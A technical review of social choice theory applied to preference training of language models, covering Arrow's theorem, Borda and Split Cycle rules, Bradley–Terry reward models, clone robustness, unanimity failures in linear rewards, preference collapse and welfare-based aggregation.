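The most obvious way to avoid Arrow's impossibility is to measure strength of preference, which a developer can do by asking raters for scores. If the scores are comparable between people, ranking responses by average score meets all of Arrow's other conditions, including that the order of A and B depends only on their own scores. Comparability is essential. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, cite proofs that the impossibility remains if the only addition is each person's strength of preference on a private scale. Maskin doubts that anyone can get reliable scores. Offering someone a choice between x and y can show which they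 prefer, but no similar experiment shows how much they prefer it. People can also exaggerate their scores, even when there are only two options.

Conitzer and colleagues point out that a theorem similar to Arrow's covers rules that only pick a winner, so it doesn't help much that an AI system needs a good response and not a full ranking. In a related proposal, described in aashishreddy's essay *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Korinek and Balwit would have AI systems follow a partial ordering of values that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding loss of life, and fall back on fundamental rights where society really disagrees. This is sensible but settles little. In the comic-sketch example, the raters agree only that B is better than C, so the system shouldn't refuse, but they still disagree about A and B. In the job example, they agree on nothing. And if a ranking requires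 unanimity, each rater has a veto. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that rules based on rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only by weakening independence.

It is more promising to drop Arrow's requirement that a rule work for every possible combination of rankings. If people disagree only about one thing, such as how blunt an AI should be, majority preferences don't cycle, and majority rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions, leaving ties aside. Cycles are rare in public elections, which suggests that majority rule often comes close to meeting those conditions even when disagreements are less simple. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* makes the similar point that worst-case theory in general can rule out methods that perform well on realistic data.

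A language model's policy is already a lottery that gives each response a probability. Holliday and colleagues treat a training method as a rule that takes a profile and a starting model and returns such a lottery. Arrow's theorem does not cover these methods because it concerns rules that return rankings, but the methods can violate other reasonable conditions. Holliday and colleagues proved that Nash learning violates monotonicity whenever its penalty for moving away from the starting model is below a certain bound. A response can then become less likely because a rater ranked it higher.

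Separate answers make each user a dictator, but only over their own conversations, where few people would object.

### Two weaker versions of independence

Maskin argues that independence is too strict because it forbids a rule to use evidence about how strongly people feel. In the comic-sketch example, the 45 who prefer B to A rank a refusal between them, while the 55 who prefer A to B rank nothing between them. That suggests the 45 care more about which of the two they get.

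Suppose a person's satisfaction with each of three responses is a random number between 0 and 1, and an outsider sees only the ranking. On average, the top response then scores ¾, the middle one ½ and the bottom one ¼. The expected gap is ½ between two responses with a third between them, and ¼ between neighbours. Applied to the sketch, this gives

$$45 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 22.5 \text{ for B over A}, \qquad 55 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 13.75 \text{ for A over B}$$

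If the 45 move C to last place, their total falls to 11.25 and A comes out ahead, as with the Borda count. Maskin proves that, for any distribution that treats the responses symmetrically, the average gap between two responses is larger when a third is ranked between them.

His modified condition lets the collective order of x and y depend on how each person orders them and on how many other responses each person ranks between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with several undemanding ones. These include treating voters equally, treating options equally, and not letting small changes in the electorate cause sudden jumps in the result.

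Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, but later papers cover finite numbers. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, add a condition that small changes in preferences must not affect the outcome too much. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that with more than three options, Maskin's condition, unanimity and equal treatment are enough to single out the Borda rule. With exactly three options, Gendler's *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) shows that other rules can also qualify.

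The modified condition still rules out some familiar spoiler effects. In an example Maskin bases on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump ≻ Kasich ≻ Rubio, 35% rank Kasich ≻ Trump ≻ Rubio and 25% rank Rubio ≻ Kasich ≻ Trump. Trump has the most first-place votes, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would have the most. No voter ranks Rubio between the other two in either case, so under a rule that meets Maskin's condition, the choice between them cannot depend on Rubio's position.

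This is a good defence of the Borda count when the options are few and clearly different. It is much less convincing for a language model's responses. Maskin assumes an outsider who cannot tell the options apart in advance, but a developer can easily tell that a response is a rewording of B. If a rater ranks the rewording between B and A, the Borda count gives B extra points even though the rater has revealed nothing about how much they dislike A.

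Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken independence in a way that favors majorities. Under their condition, if x defeats y in one election and each voter ranks the two the same way in a second election as in the first, x must still defeat y unless the second election has new or stronger cycles involving them. Together with five other conditions, this leads to a method called Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest win in each majority cycle and lets all other wins stand. Holliday and Pacuit also relax Arrow's requirement of a complete ordering, because they show that their approach needs both changes to escape impossibility results.

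| Example | Borda count chooses | Split Cycle chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Comic sketch | B, the gentler version | A, the full sketch |
| Leaving a job | y, the long answer | x, the short answer |

In the job example, Split Cycle discards z's 20-point win over x, which leaves x undefeated. Both methods treat raters equally and respect unanimity, yet they disagree in both examples. Arrow's theorem doesn't help a developer choose between them. The choice depends on whether the developer trusts a third response as evidence of how strongly people feel, and whether strong feelings should ever outweigh a majority.

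### Putting the options in context

Peitler and Schlag go further than Maskin and use strength of preference directly. They borrow an example in which five kindergarten children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x. Under independence, the choice can depend only on how the children order x and y, and anyone who saw only that would choose x.

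They also find a second assumption hidden in Arrow's framework, which they call menu independence: taking an option off the menu must not change the order of the rest. Relaxing either assumption a little is enough to restore a consistent collective ordering, unanimity and equal treatment of all individuals. In both cases the only rule that remains is a sum of satisfactions,

$$\sum_i u_i(x)$$

where each person's scale runs from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. If menu independence gives way, the scale covers only the options on the menu. If independence of irrelevant alternatives gives way, it covers every possible option, including those that are not currently available.

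The comic-sketch example shows the difference. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses, and let b be how satisfied the 55 are with B, on their scale from 0 for a refusal to 1 for the full sketch. A scores 55 and B scores 45 + 55b, so B wins if b is above about 0.18. If the developer removes refusals from the menu, B becomes the worst option for the 55 and falls to 0 on their menu-based scale, so A wins by 55 to 45. On the scale that covers every possible option, a refusal is still the 55's zero, so B's score doesn't change and B still wins.

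Neither version suits a language model perfectly. The menu-based rule lets a developer change the winner by changing the menu. The other rule needs a list of all possible responses, which is practically endless and includes responses such as an abusive tirade. A rater who barely minds the tirade would get more say over A and B than one horrified by it, because the horror stretches the second rater's scale and shrinks the difference between A and B. The method also requires each person's preferences between lotteries, which ordinary comparisons do not reveal.

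*Accounting for Context* (2026) combines ethical theories instead of people, and weights each theory by how much credence a person gives it in each situation. This method departs even from unanimity, which may be tolerable when the "voters" are theories in one person's mind but would be very hard to defend to a group of raters who all agreed.

### When the rule sees only a sample

Arrow assumed that the rule takes everyone's full ranking as input. In Qiu's model, it takes only a sample and must choose from a limited set of policies, each of which now ranks several responses on every issue. Because the sample is random, Qiu requires each condition to hold with a probability that quickly approaches 1 as the sample grows.

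- Unanimity: if two available policies differ only in the order of two responses on one issue, and everyone prefers the same order, the rule does not choose the policy with the other order.
- Independence: if two populations split the same way between two responses, the rule orders those responses the same way for both.
- Convergence: unless a population is evenly split between two responses, the rule settles on one order for them, though not necessarily the majority's.

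Qiu doesn't need a separate condition against dictators, because the rule cannot tell people apart.

Qiu's weak impossibility theorem shows that no rule meets all three conditions when every combination of rankings is available and each issue has three or more responses. To prove this, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks, each with a single ranking. No pair of responses can then tie, so by convergence the rule settles on a definite ranking as the sample grows. Arrow's theorem now applies with blocks as voters, so one block would have to be a dictator, but the rule cannot distinguish that block from the others. Collecting more data therefore does not get around Arrow's theorem. A lottery that follows one randomly drawn rater does, but it fails convergence because its result stays random however large the sample.

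Qiu's strong theorem also covers models that cannot learn every combination of rankings. He illustrates it with a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for three defendants, one accused of a $5,000 burglary, one of a $50,000 burglary and one of fraud. The jury considers it unfair to punish the smaller burglary more harshly than the larger one, which rules out some combinations of rankings.

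If we make the ranking for the smaller burglary more lenient in any available combination, the result is still available, whereas a harsher ranking might not be. Qiu calls the lenient order privileged. In general, u is privileged over v if, for every available policy that ranks v above u, the policy that differs only in swapping them is also available. An arrow from u to v represents this relation. For the smaller burglary, the arrows run from acquittal to community service to prison, but not in reverse. The fraud case is unrelated to the burglaries, so the jury may rank its outcomes in any order. Arrows therefore run both ways between every pair of outcomes, forming a loop from acquittal to community service to prison and back to acquittal.

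Qiu proves that no rule can meet all the conditions if at least one issue has a loop through three or more responses, even though independence and convergence now apply only to pairs with arrows in both directions. The loop is in the set of available policies and doesn't depend on whether the majorities among raters form a cycle. Conversely, he proves that for any pattern of arrows without such a loop, there is some set of policies, with at least those arrows, for which a rule can meet all the conditions. Whether the conditions can be met for every set of policies without a loop is an open question.

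Avoiding loops is a narrow way out of the theorem. Qiu shows that the arrows are transitive: if u is privileged over v and v over w, then u is privileged over w. A response with two-way arrows to two others would therefore form a loop with them. Without loops, independence and convergence apply only to isolated pairs of responses, where a majority vote already works.

Qiu suggests that language models have tendencies, such as treating similar requests alike or falling back on a default, that limit them much as fairness limits the jury, though these tendencies are less clear-cut. But the impossibility still applies if even one issue is unrestricted. If a model can learn any ranking of the full sketch, the gentler version and the refusal without changing how it handles other requests, no amount of data will let a developer meet all three conditions.

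## How standard preference training counts votes

Every rule that combines people's rankings into a collective ranking violates at least one of Arrow's conditions for some sets of rankings. Developers who use RLHF rarely choose which condition to violate, because their voting rule follows from the formula they use to fit the reward model and the way they prepare the data.

### Why reward models rank by Borda score

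Under idealised conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. They credit the result in this form to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues, and trace its main equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF.

The proof assumes that the developer knows P(y ≻ z), the share of people who prefer y to z, for every pair of responses. It also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score without affecting the others. The two responses in each comparison are independent random draws from a pool D. The Borda score of a response is then its chance of beating a random draw from the pool, where a draw of the same response counts as a tie:

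$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[P(y \succ z)\right]$$

With σ(t) short for 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), fitting minimises

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\left[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\right]$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero:

$$D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\right] = 0$$

Dividing by D(y) and rearranging gives

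$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\right]$$

The right-hand side is the model's predicted win rate for y against the pool. It is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, because every response is compared with the same pool. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

In the comic-sketch example, A is the full sketch, B is the gentler version and C is a refusal. Fifty-five raters ranked them A ≻ B ≻ C, and 45 ranked them B ≻ C ≻ A. If the developer compares every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C.

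| Contest | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model exactly predicts each response's average win rate against the other two, which is 55% for A, 72.5% for B and 22.5% for C. But the percentages it predicts for individual pairs are all wrong. For example, it predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

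Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring responses that are broadly acceptable over those with intense or majority support. That is attractive when the alternative is a response that 45% of people like least. They also mention the classic complaint that the Borda count rewards blandness, which seems a real risk for a system that writes comedy.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also exploit the rule. If the 55 pretended to prefer refusals to the gentler version, B would drop from 145 points to 90, C would rise to 100, and A would win with 110.

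### Majority labels change the winner

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the raters' judgments of each pair with the majority's verdict before they fit the reward model. In the example's data, A would then beat both B and C every time, and B would beat C every time. The theorem still holds, but a response's Borda score now depends only on how many other responses it beats. Ranking by that number is called Copeland's rule. A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none, so A gets the highest reward.

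The same opinions from the same 100 people thus produce B if the developer keeps their individual judgments and A if the developer keeps only the majority's. A team might regard discarding the minority's judgments as removing noise and never discuss it as a choice between voting rules.

(When one response wins all its recorded comparisons, no finite score is high enough to fit the data perfectly. Developers can add a small penalty on large scores, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores still follow the Borda order.)

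Small panels of raters may not be enough to change the winner. Imagine that a fresh panel judges each pair on each of many similar requests, and let q be the chance that a panel's majority prefers A to B. The chance that it prefers A to C is also q, and every panel prefers B to C. A then comes first only if

$$q + q > (1 - q) + 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If 55% of the public is on A's side, q, the chance that a panel's majority sides with A, is 57% for panels of three and 63% for panels of eleven. A panel needs 19 raters for q to exceed two thirds. If 60% of the public were on A's side, five raters would be enough. Ten raters per prompt counts as a lot, so taking the majority's verdict on a close question will often still leave the Borda winner ranked first.

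In the example about leaving a job, each of the three responses beats one of the others. Exact majority labels would give all three the same reward, so the policy would keep the starting model's preferences. With individual judgments, the long answer came first.

### Near-copies of a response

The Borda score depends on the pool as well as on people's opinions, so extra copies of an answer can change which response wins. Suppose the pool for the comic-sketch request contains many versions of each answer, that raters split evenly between versions of the same answer, and that a share w of the pool are refusals. A version of the full sketch then differs from a version of the gentler one by

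$$\text{Borda}(A) - \text{Borda}(B) = 0.05\,(1 - w) - 0.45\,w = 0.05 - 0.5\,w$$

The full sketch gets a higher reward than the gentler version if refusals make up less than 10% of the pool, and a lower reward if they make up more. In a pool of 20 responses, the full sketch ranks first if there is one refusal, and the gentler version does if there are three. Hardly any developer would think of the number of refusals as a decision about how edgy the jokes should be.

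In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes any other reward. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting lacks this property and propose a fix.

The repair treats each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight w(y) of a response is the share of the whole space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the pool. Fitting then minimises

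$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z)) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

where λ sets a penalty on large scores. When two responses are close together, they share the weight that one of them would have had. In a worked example, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response next to one of the corners changes the weights of the two distant responses only to 0.34 and 0.24. The close pair has a combined weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the single response before.

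Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions of romance got the highest average reward, but art overtook romance once the researchers added near-copies. With the weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the averages. The team presents this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about how common the problem is in real training data.

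The weights make the outcome stable but not neutral. In the comic-sketch example, the outcome would depend on the size of the region the refusals occupy rather than on how many there are, and whoever chooses the map of the space decides whether that region is larger or smaller than 10%.

The proof also assumes that people's choices change gradually as the text changes, so raters must be nearly evenly split between near-copies. That assumption fails if everyone notices a small flaw. In the earlier case, the pool holds A, B and a slightly clumsier rewording of B that everyone ranks just below B. Even if A has half the weight and the two versions of B have a quarter each, B's weighted win rate is 0.60 and A's is 0.525, so B still gets the higher reward although 55% of raters prefer A to B.

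### Rewards that reverse a unanimous preference

An unrestricted reward model never ranks a response below one that everybody likes less, because the Borda count never does. Real reward models are restricted because they calculate every score from the same parameters. This lets them score new responses, but changing one score changes others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest restricted form, a linear reward. Each response has a list of numerical features x(y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

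$$r_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot x(y)$$

This resembles a common design in which a language model turns the text into features and a final layer weights them. Ge and colleagues proved that such a reward, once fitted, can rank a response below one that every rater considers worse. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry formula and a wide class of similar ones, even if the developer has everyone's complete ranking.

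*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example of how this can happen with a single rater. In the version below, the two features are detail and warmth. The rater values a unit of detail at half a point and a unit of warmth at one point. The model's two weights can be any numbers whose squares add up to 1.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the rater | Fitted reward |
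|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers c to b, but c gets the lower reward. Weights in the rater's proportions would have ranked all three responses correctly. Fitting does not select them because their total loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the fitted weights, which place nearly all the weight on detail. Two of the three comparisons involve a, whose extra unit of detail can produce a big score gap and a confident correct prediction. Since b and c are nearly the same, getting their order wrong adds very little to the loss.

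The example only works if the weights are limited, and disagreement among raters limits them without anyone imposing a cap. If some people prefer y to z and others prefer z to y, a large gap between the two scores makes the predictions badly wrong for one group or the other. Fitting therefore keeps the gaps small, which limits the range of scores, so a larger gap for one comparison leaves less of that range for the others.

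Ge and colleagues' proof uses two groups of raters and six responses, which form three pairs of near-copies. The groups disagree about almost everything, but every rater prefers c′ to its near-copy c. The fitted reward still ranks c above c′.

More flexible rewards don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy found similar cases for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, using only three raters, though the number of responses in their construction rises from eight for degree two to 112 for degree ten. They also found such cases for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the network's parameters stay within certain bounds. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks, including the kind that language models use.

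All of these results prove that failures can occur, but not how often they would. Large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then be more helpful and less harmful than another and still get a lower reward. That would be hard to defend as a compromise, because the response is better on both principles.

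### Rewards that contradict a consistent majority

A rule is pairwise majority consistent if, whenever the majority's preferences on all pairs form a single ranking, it returns that ranking. The unrestricted Bradley–Terry model fails this test in the comic-sketch example, where majorities support A ≻ B ≻ C but the rewards give B ≻ A ≻ C. Ge and colleagues proved that linear rewards can fail it too, even when some linear reward would produce the majority's ranking.

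Whether this is a fault depends on one's view of majority rule. Hollender and Kraiczy themselves doubt that a developer should always want the property, because the outcome would then flip suddenly when a group grows from 49% to 51%, as it does under a maximal lottery. There is no similar defence for overruling a preference that everyone shares.

### Repairs and their limits

Fitting a linear reward to majority verdicts restores majority consistency but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority, because such a rule treats a 51% majority and a 100% majority alike. Their solution, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, tracks unanimous pairs separately. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could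 put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both majority consistency and unanimity with a manageable amount of computing, but the guarantee assumes that each rater's ranking fits some linear reward.

Another approach is to keep the training formula and change the data. A comparison's direction is the mix of features on which its two responses differ, and its length is how much they differ. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear reward respects unanimity if comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, as long as at least two raters want different things. With such data, each rater's loss depends only on the size of θ and its angle to the rater's own weights. If θ gave a lower reward to a change that everyone wants, tilting θ towards that change would reduce its angle to every rater's weights and therefore reduce every loss, so θ could not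 have been the best fit.

A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling the feature differences before fitting. Covering all directions evenly is much harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Evenly distributed directions are not enough, because the guarantee can fail if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. Lengths can vary as long as they vary in the same way for every direction and every rater. Even with ideal data, the reward can still contradict a consistent majority.

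Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead let each response's reward depart from the linear formula by its own correction, or slack:

$$r(y) = \theta \cdot x(y) + \varepsilon_y$$

Their method finds the smallest total slack for which the rewards respect every unanimous preference and every majority. For instance, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can't put the middle one first, but a slack of just over 1 on that response is enough. If the majorities form cycles, the method drops enough of them to break the cycles, but it never drops a unanimous preference.

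A new response has no slack, so only the linear part can score it. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore added a second version that also penalises the linear part for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On real data from a deliberation experiment, its linear reward had 16.12% fewer such violations than a standard linear Bradley–Terry model, which is a useful improvement but leaves most of the violations in place.

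An and colleagues replace the training formula with ones that imitate other voting rules. One imitates the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. For the comic sketch, A ≻ B ≻ C contradicts 90 judgments and B ≻ A ≻ C contradicts 100, so the Kemeny rule puts A first. The smooth version charges

$$\sigma\!\left(-\frac{r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})}{\tau}\right)$$

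for each judgment. When τ is small, this is close to 1 if the reward contradicts the judgment and close to 0 if it agrees. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the charge never grows beyond 1, so a large mistake costs no more than a moderate one.

Another of their formulas, meant to imitate Copeland's rule, uses a curve that also levels off in both directions, plus a small penalty on large score gaps. An and colleagues prove that, for one pair in isolation, it favors the response most people prefer. But the Bradley–Terry formula does too, and the rules differ only when several pairs share the same scores. When the curve is steep and the penalty small, their formula also adds a nearly fixed amount to the loss for each contradicted judgment, so it would follow Kemeny's rule more closely than Copeland's.

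Their comparison of methods also lists a linear version of the Kemeny rule as respecting unanimity, but Ge and colleagues showed that it can violate unanimity. A voting rule can lose a basic property when the reward model can't produce every ranking, so developers who want such a property need to check that the rule still has it under that restriction.

### From a small lead to a near-certainty

Even if a reward model puts the right response first, the policy may give the others hardly any probability. For two responses, the reward gap matches the raters' split exactly. If a share s of raters prefer A, the policy at the optimum satisfies

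$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)} \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{\beta}$$

The table shows how often the policy gives A when 55% of raters prefer it.

| Starting model gives A | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 1.2% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 99.996% |
| 90% | 92% | 98.5% | 99.9995% |

The policy reproduces the raters' 55–45 split only if it starts with equal probability on both responses and β = 1. With no penalty (β = 0), it puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of training methods, calls this preference collapse.

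With a small β, the problem comes from the starting model instead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that if the starting model almost never gives one of two responses, the trained policy will almost never give it either, whatever the raters prefer. In the table, a model that initially gives A 1% of the time barely changes at β = 1, even though a majority prefers A. Replacing KL with other standard measures of distance does not solve this.

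A developer can't get proportional behaviour just by strengthening the penalty for departing from the starting model. With a weak penalty, the trained model almost never behaves as the minority prefers, while a strong one preserves whatever the starting model favoured.

The raters whose favorite response loses need not be a minority. With all three comic-sketch responses in the pool, B's reward is 0.53 higher than A's. If the starting model gives the three equally often and β is 10, the trained policy gives B 99.5% of the time. The 55 raters who like A best would see it about once in 200 answers.

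*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested pooled training on real opinions and found that it leans towards the most popular option. The data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. The paper simulated 100 decisions with 100 options each, in which every voter approved only their favourite. A single model trained on everyone's combined data chose the option with the most approvals in 84% of decisions. This is consistent with the Borda theorem, because an option that many people like best often has a high Borda score as well. Rules designed to be proportional spread satisfaction more evenly and did better for the voter at the 25th percentile of satisfaction.

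### Averaging people's values

A developer could also learn each person's values first and then average them, instead of pooling judgments. Researchers proposed this for the Moral Machine in 2018. Each person gets a preference vector, a list of weights for features such as the number of pedestrians a crash would kill, and a self-driving car follows the average. This seems like a compromise in which every group has influence in proportion to its size.

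Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that a minority gets less than that. They consider two groups whose members all share their group's values, and options whose features are equally likely to point in any direction. Two vectors then disagree about a share of all choices equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. The average vector lies between those of the two groups, and whenever it disagrees with the majority it agrees with the minority. The minority's share of the disputes is therefore

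$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}$$

If the minority is a share α of the population and the two groups' vectors have equal length and an angle φ between them, the angle on top is

$$\arctan\left(\frac{\alpha \sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha) + \alpha\cos\varphi}\right)$$

which gives these results.

| Choices the groups dispute | Disputes a 20% minority wins | Disputes a 45% minority wins |
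|---|---|---|
| One third | 18.2% | 44.5% |
| Half | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| Two thirds | 11.6% | 41.8% |
| Five sixths | 6.0% | 36.4% |

When the groups mostly agree, the result is close to proportional. As their values approach direct opposition, the two vectors cancel out more, and the remainder points in the majority's direction. The minority loses the most influence when it disagrees with the majority about the most choices. Averaging is still less one-sided than a majority vote on each choice, which would give the minority none of the disputed choices.

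That changes if people report their values strategically. Suppose a 20% minority has a vector at right angles to the majority's. If the majority reports a vector tilted 14.5° away from the minority's, the average then points exactly along the majority's true vector. Feffer and colleagues proved that if the reports settle at a point where neither group wants to change its own, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and strongly opposed, the reports never settle. With a 45% minority, they never settle once the groups disagree on more than about 70% of choices.

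According to Feffer and colleagues, members of a group could answer strategically without conspiring, but they would need to know how large each group is and which direction the average points. Paid raters seldom know either, so the honest case probably describes current training better. The strategic case would matter more if a developer announced a public vote on a system's values.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the average would remove an individual's incentive to lie, but in this model the majority would then win every dispute even if everyone were honest. Following one randomly chosen person would be proportional and would also give no one a reason to lie, but it would ignore everyone else.

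RLHF doesn't average preference vectors, so these percentages don't carry over to it directly. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested reward models in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters in three groups, one preferring concise answers, one detailed and one technical. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time and made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers trained one reward model on all the data, then sorted the data into three clusters and trained a separate model on each. They measured how often the models predicted the choices of raters left out of the training data.

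| Group, as the paper labels it | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that majority preferences dominate the single model. But each group had 20 raters, so none was a majority, and the experiment didn't test what happens to a smaller group. The single model also did worse than a coin toss overall. The results do support the claims that one simple reward model can fail badly when groups want incompatible things and that separate models predict each group's choices better.

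The experiment trained reward models but no policy. To use the three reward models in a real system, a developer would have to identify which one suits each user or decide how to combine them. The automatic clusters only partly matched the true groups, even though the simulated groups preferred answers of different lengths, a difference that is easy to detect.

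## Average satisfaction and the worst-off group

A developer who trains a separate reward model for each group still has to decide how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. Majority counts and population shares can't determine those weights, because neither measures how much people care.

In the earlier example of the comic-sketch raters, A is the full sketch, B is the gentler version and C is a refusal. Each rater's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and we assume for now that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's.

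| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 55, if they don't much mind the gentler version | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The 55, if they think it ruins the joke | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The 45, in both cases | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

If the 55 don't much mind B, the gentler version, average satisfaction is 0.55 for A and 0.78 for B. If they think it ruins the joke, B's average falls to 0.505 and A's stays at 0.55. Everyone's ranking is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must give the same result in both and will miss the highest average in at least one. Majority rule picks A in both cases, while the Borda count picks B.

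Average satisfaction, or utilitarian welfare, does not depend on how satisfaction is distributed. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response that is worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. Nash welfare multiplies people's satisfaction instead of adding it, so for two people the first response scores 4 and the second scores 3. Maximin welfare counts only the worst-off person or group, who gets 2 from the first response and 1 from the second.

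A rule that picks the single response whose worst-off group does best chooses B in both versions of the sketch example. The worst-off group gets 0.6 from B in one version and 0.1 in the other, but nothing from A or C in either. Nash welfare, the product of everyone's satisfaction, also favors B both times, because one person at zero makes the product zero. But a policy can mix responses, which changes some of the results.

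| Goal | If the 55 value B at 0.6 | If the 55 value B at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | always B | always A |
| Highest Nash welfare | always B | A 50%, B 50% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | A 29%, B 71% | A 47%, B 53% |

The policies in the last row leave both groups equally satisfied, at 0.71 in the first case and 0.53 in the second. These policies would be the same if the groups had 95 and 5 members, because the calculation does not use group size.

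### Why comparisons don't reveal the average

Comparisons reveal nothing about strength of preference if raters always choose the response they like better. Real raters are less predictable, and this helps. Someone with a slight preference for one response may pick the other on a different day, while someone with a strong preference hardly ever will. The usual way to model this gives each rater their own Bradley–Terry formula, where u is that rater's satisfaction:

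$$P(\text{rater picks } x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

The parameter η measures how reliably a difference in satisfaction decides a rater's choice. At η = 1, even the largest possible difference leads the rater to pick the better response only 73% of the time. At η = 10, a difference of 0.1 is enough to reach the same 73%.

If a developer could put the same choice to one person many times, the split in that person's answers would show how strongly they felt. In a mixed population, the developer sees only the overall split, and choices do not shift in proportion to strength of feeling. At η = 5, a difference of 0.044 moves the probability of a rater's choice about 5.5 percentage points away from 50%. A difference of 1 is 23 times as large but moves the probability only nine times as far.

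Suppose that 10% of raters get 1 from response x and nothing from y, while the other 90% get 0.044 from y and nothing from x. The two responses tie 50–50, although x gives an average satisfaction of 0.10 and y only 0.04. The comparisons would look the same if everyone were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs of populations always exist unless the chance of picking a response rises linearly with the difference in satisfaction. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) applies this point to training and concludes that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Neither standard RLHF nor direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, can therefore reliably find the policy that maximizes it.

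### How much satisfaction a method can lose

A method that can't find the best average might still come close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how close with a ratio that they borrowed from voting theory:

$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case of } \frac{\text{best achievable average satisfaction}}{\text{average satisfaction the method achieves}}$$

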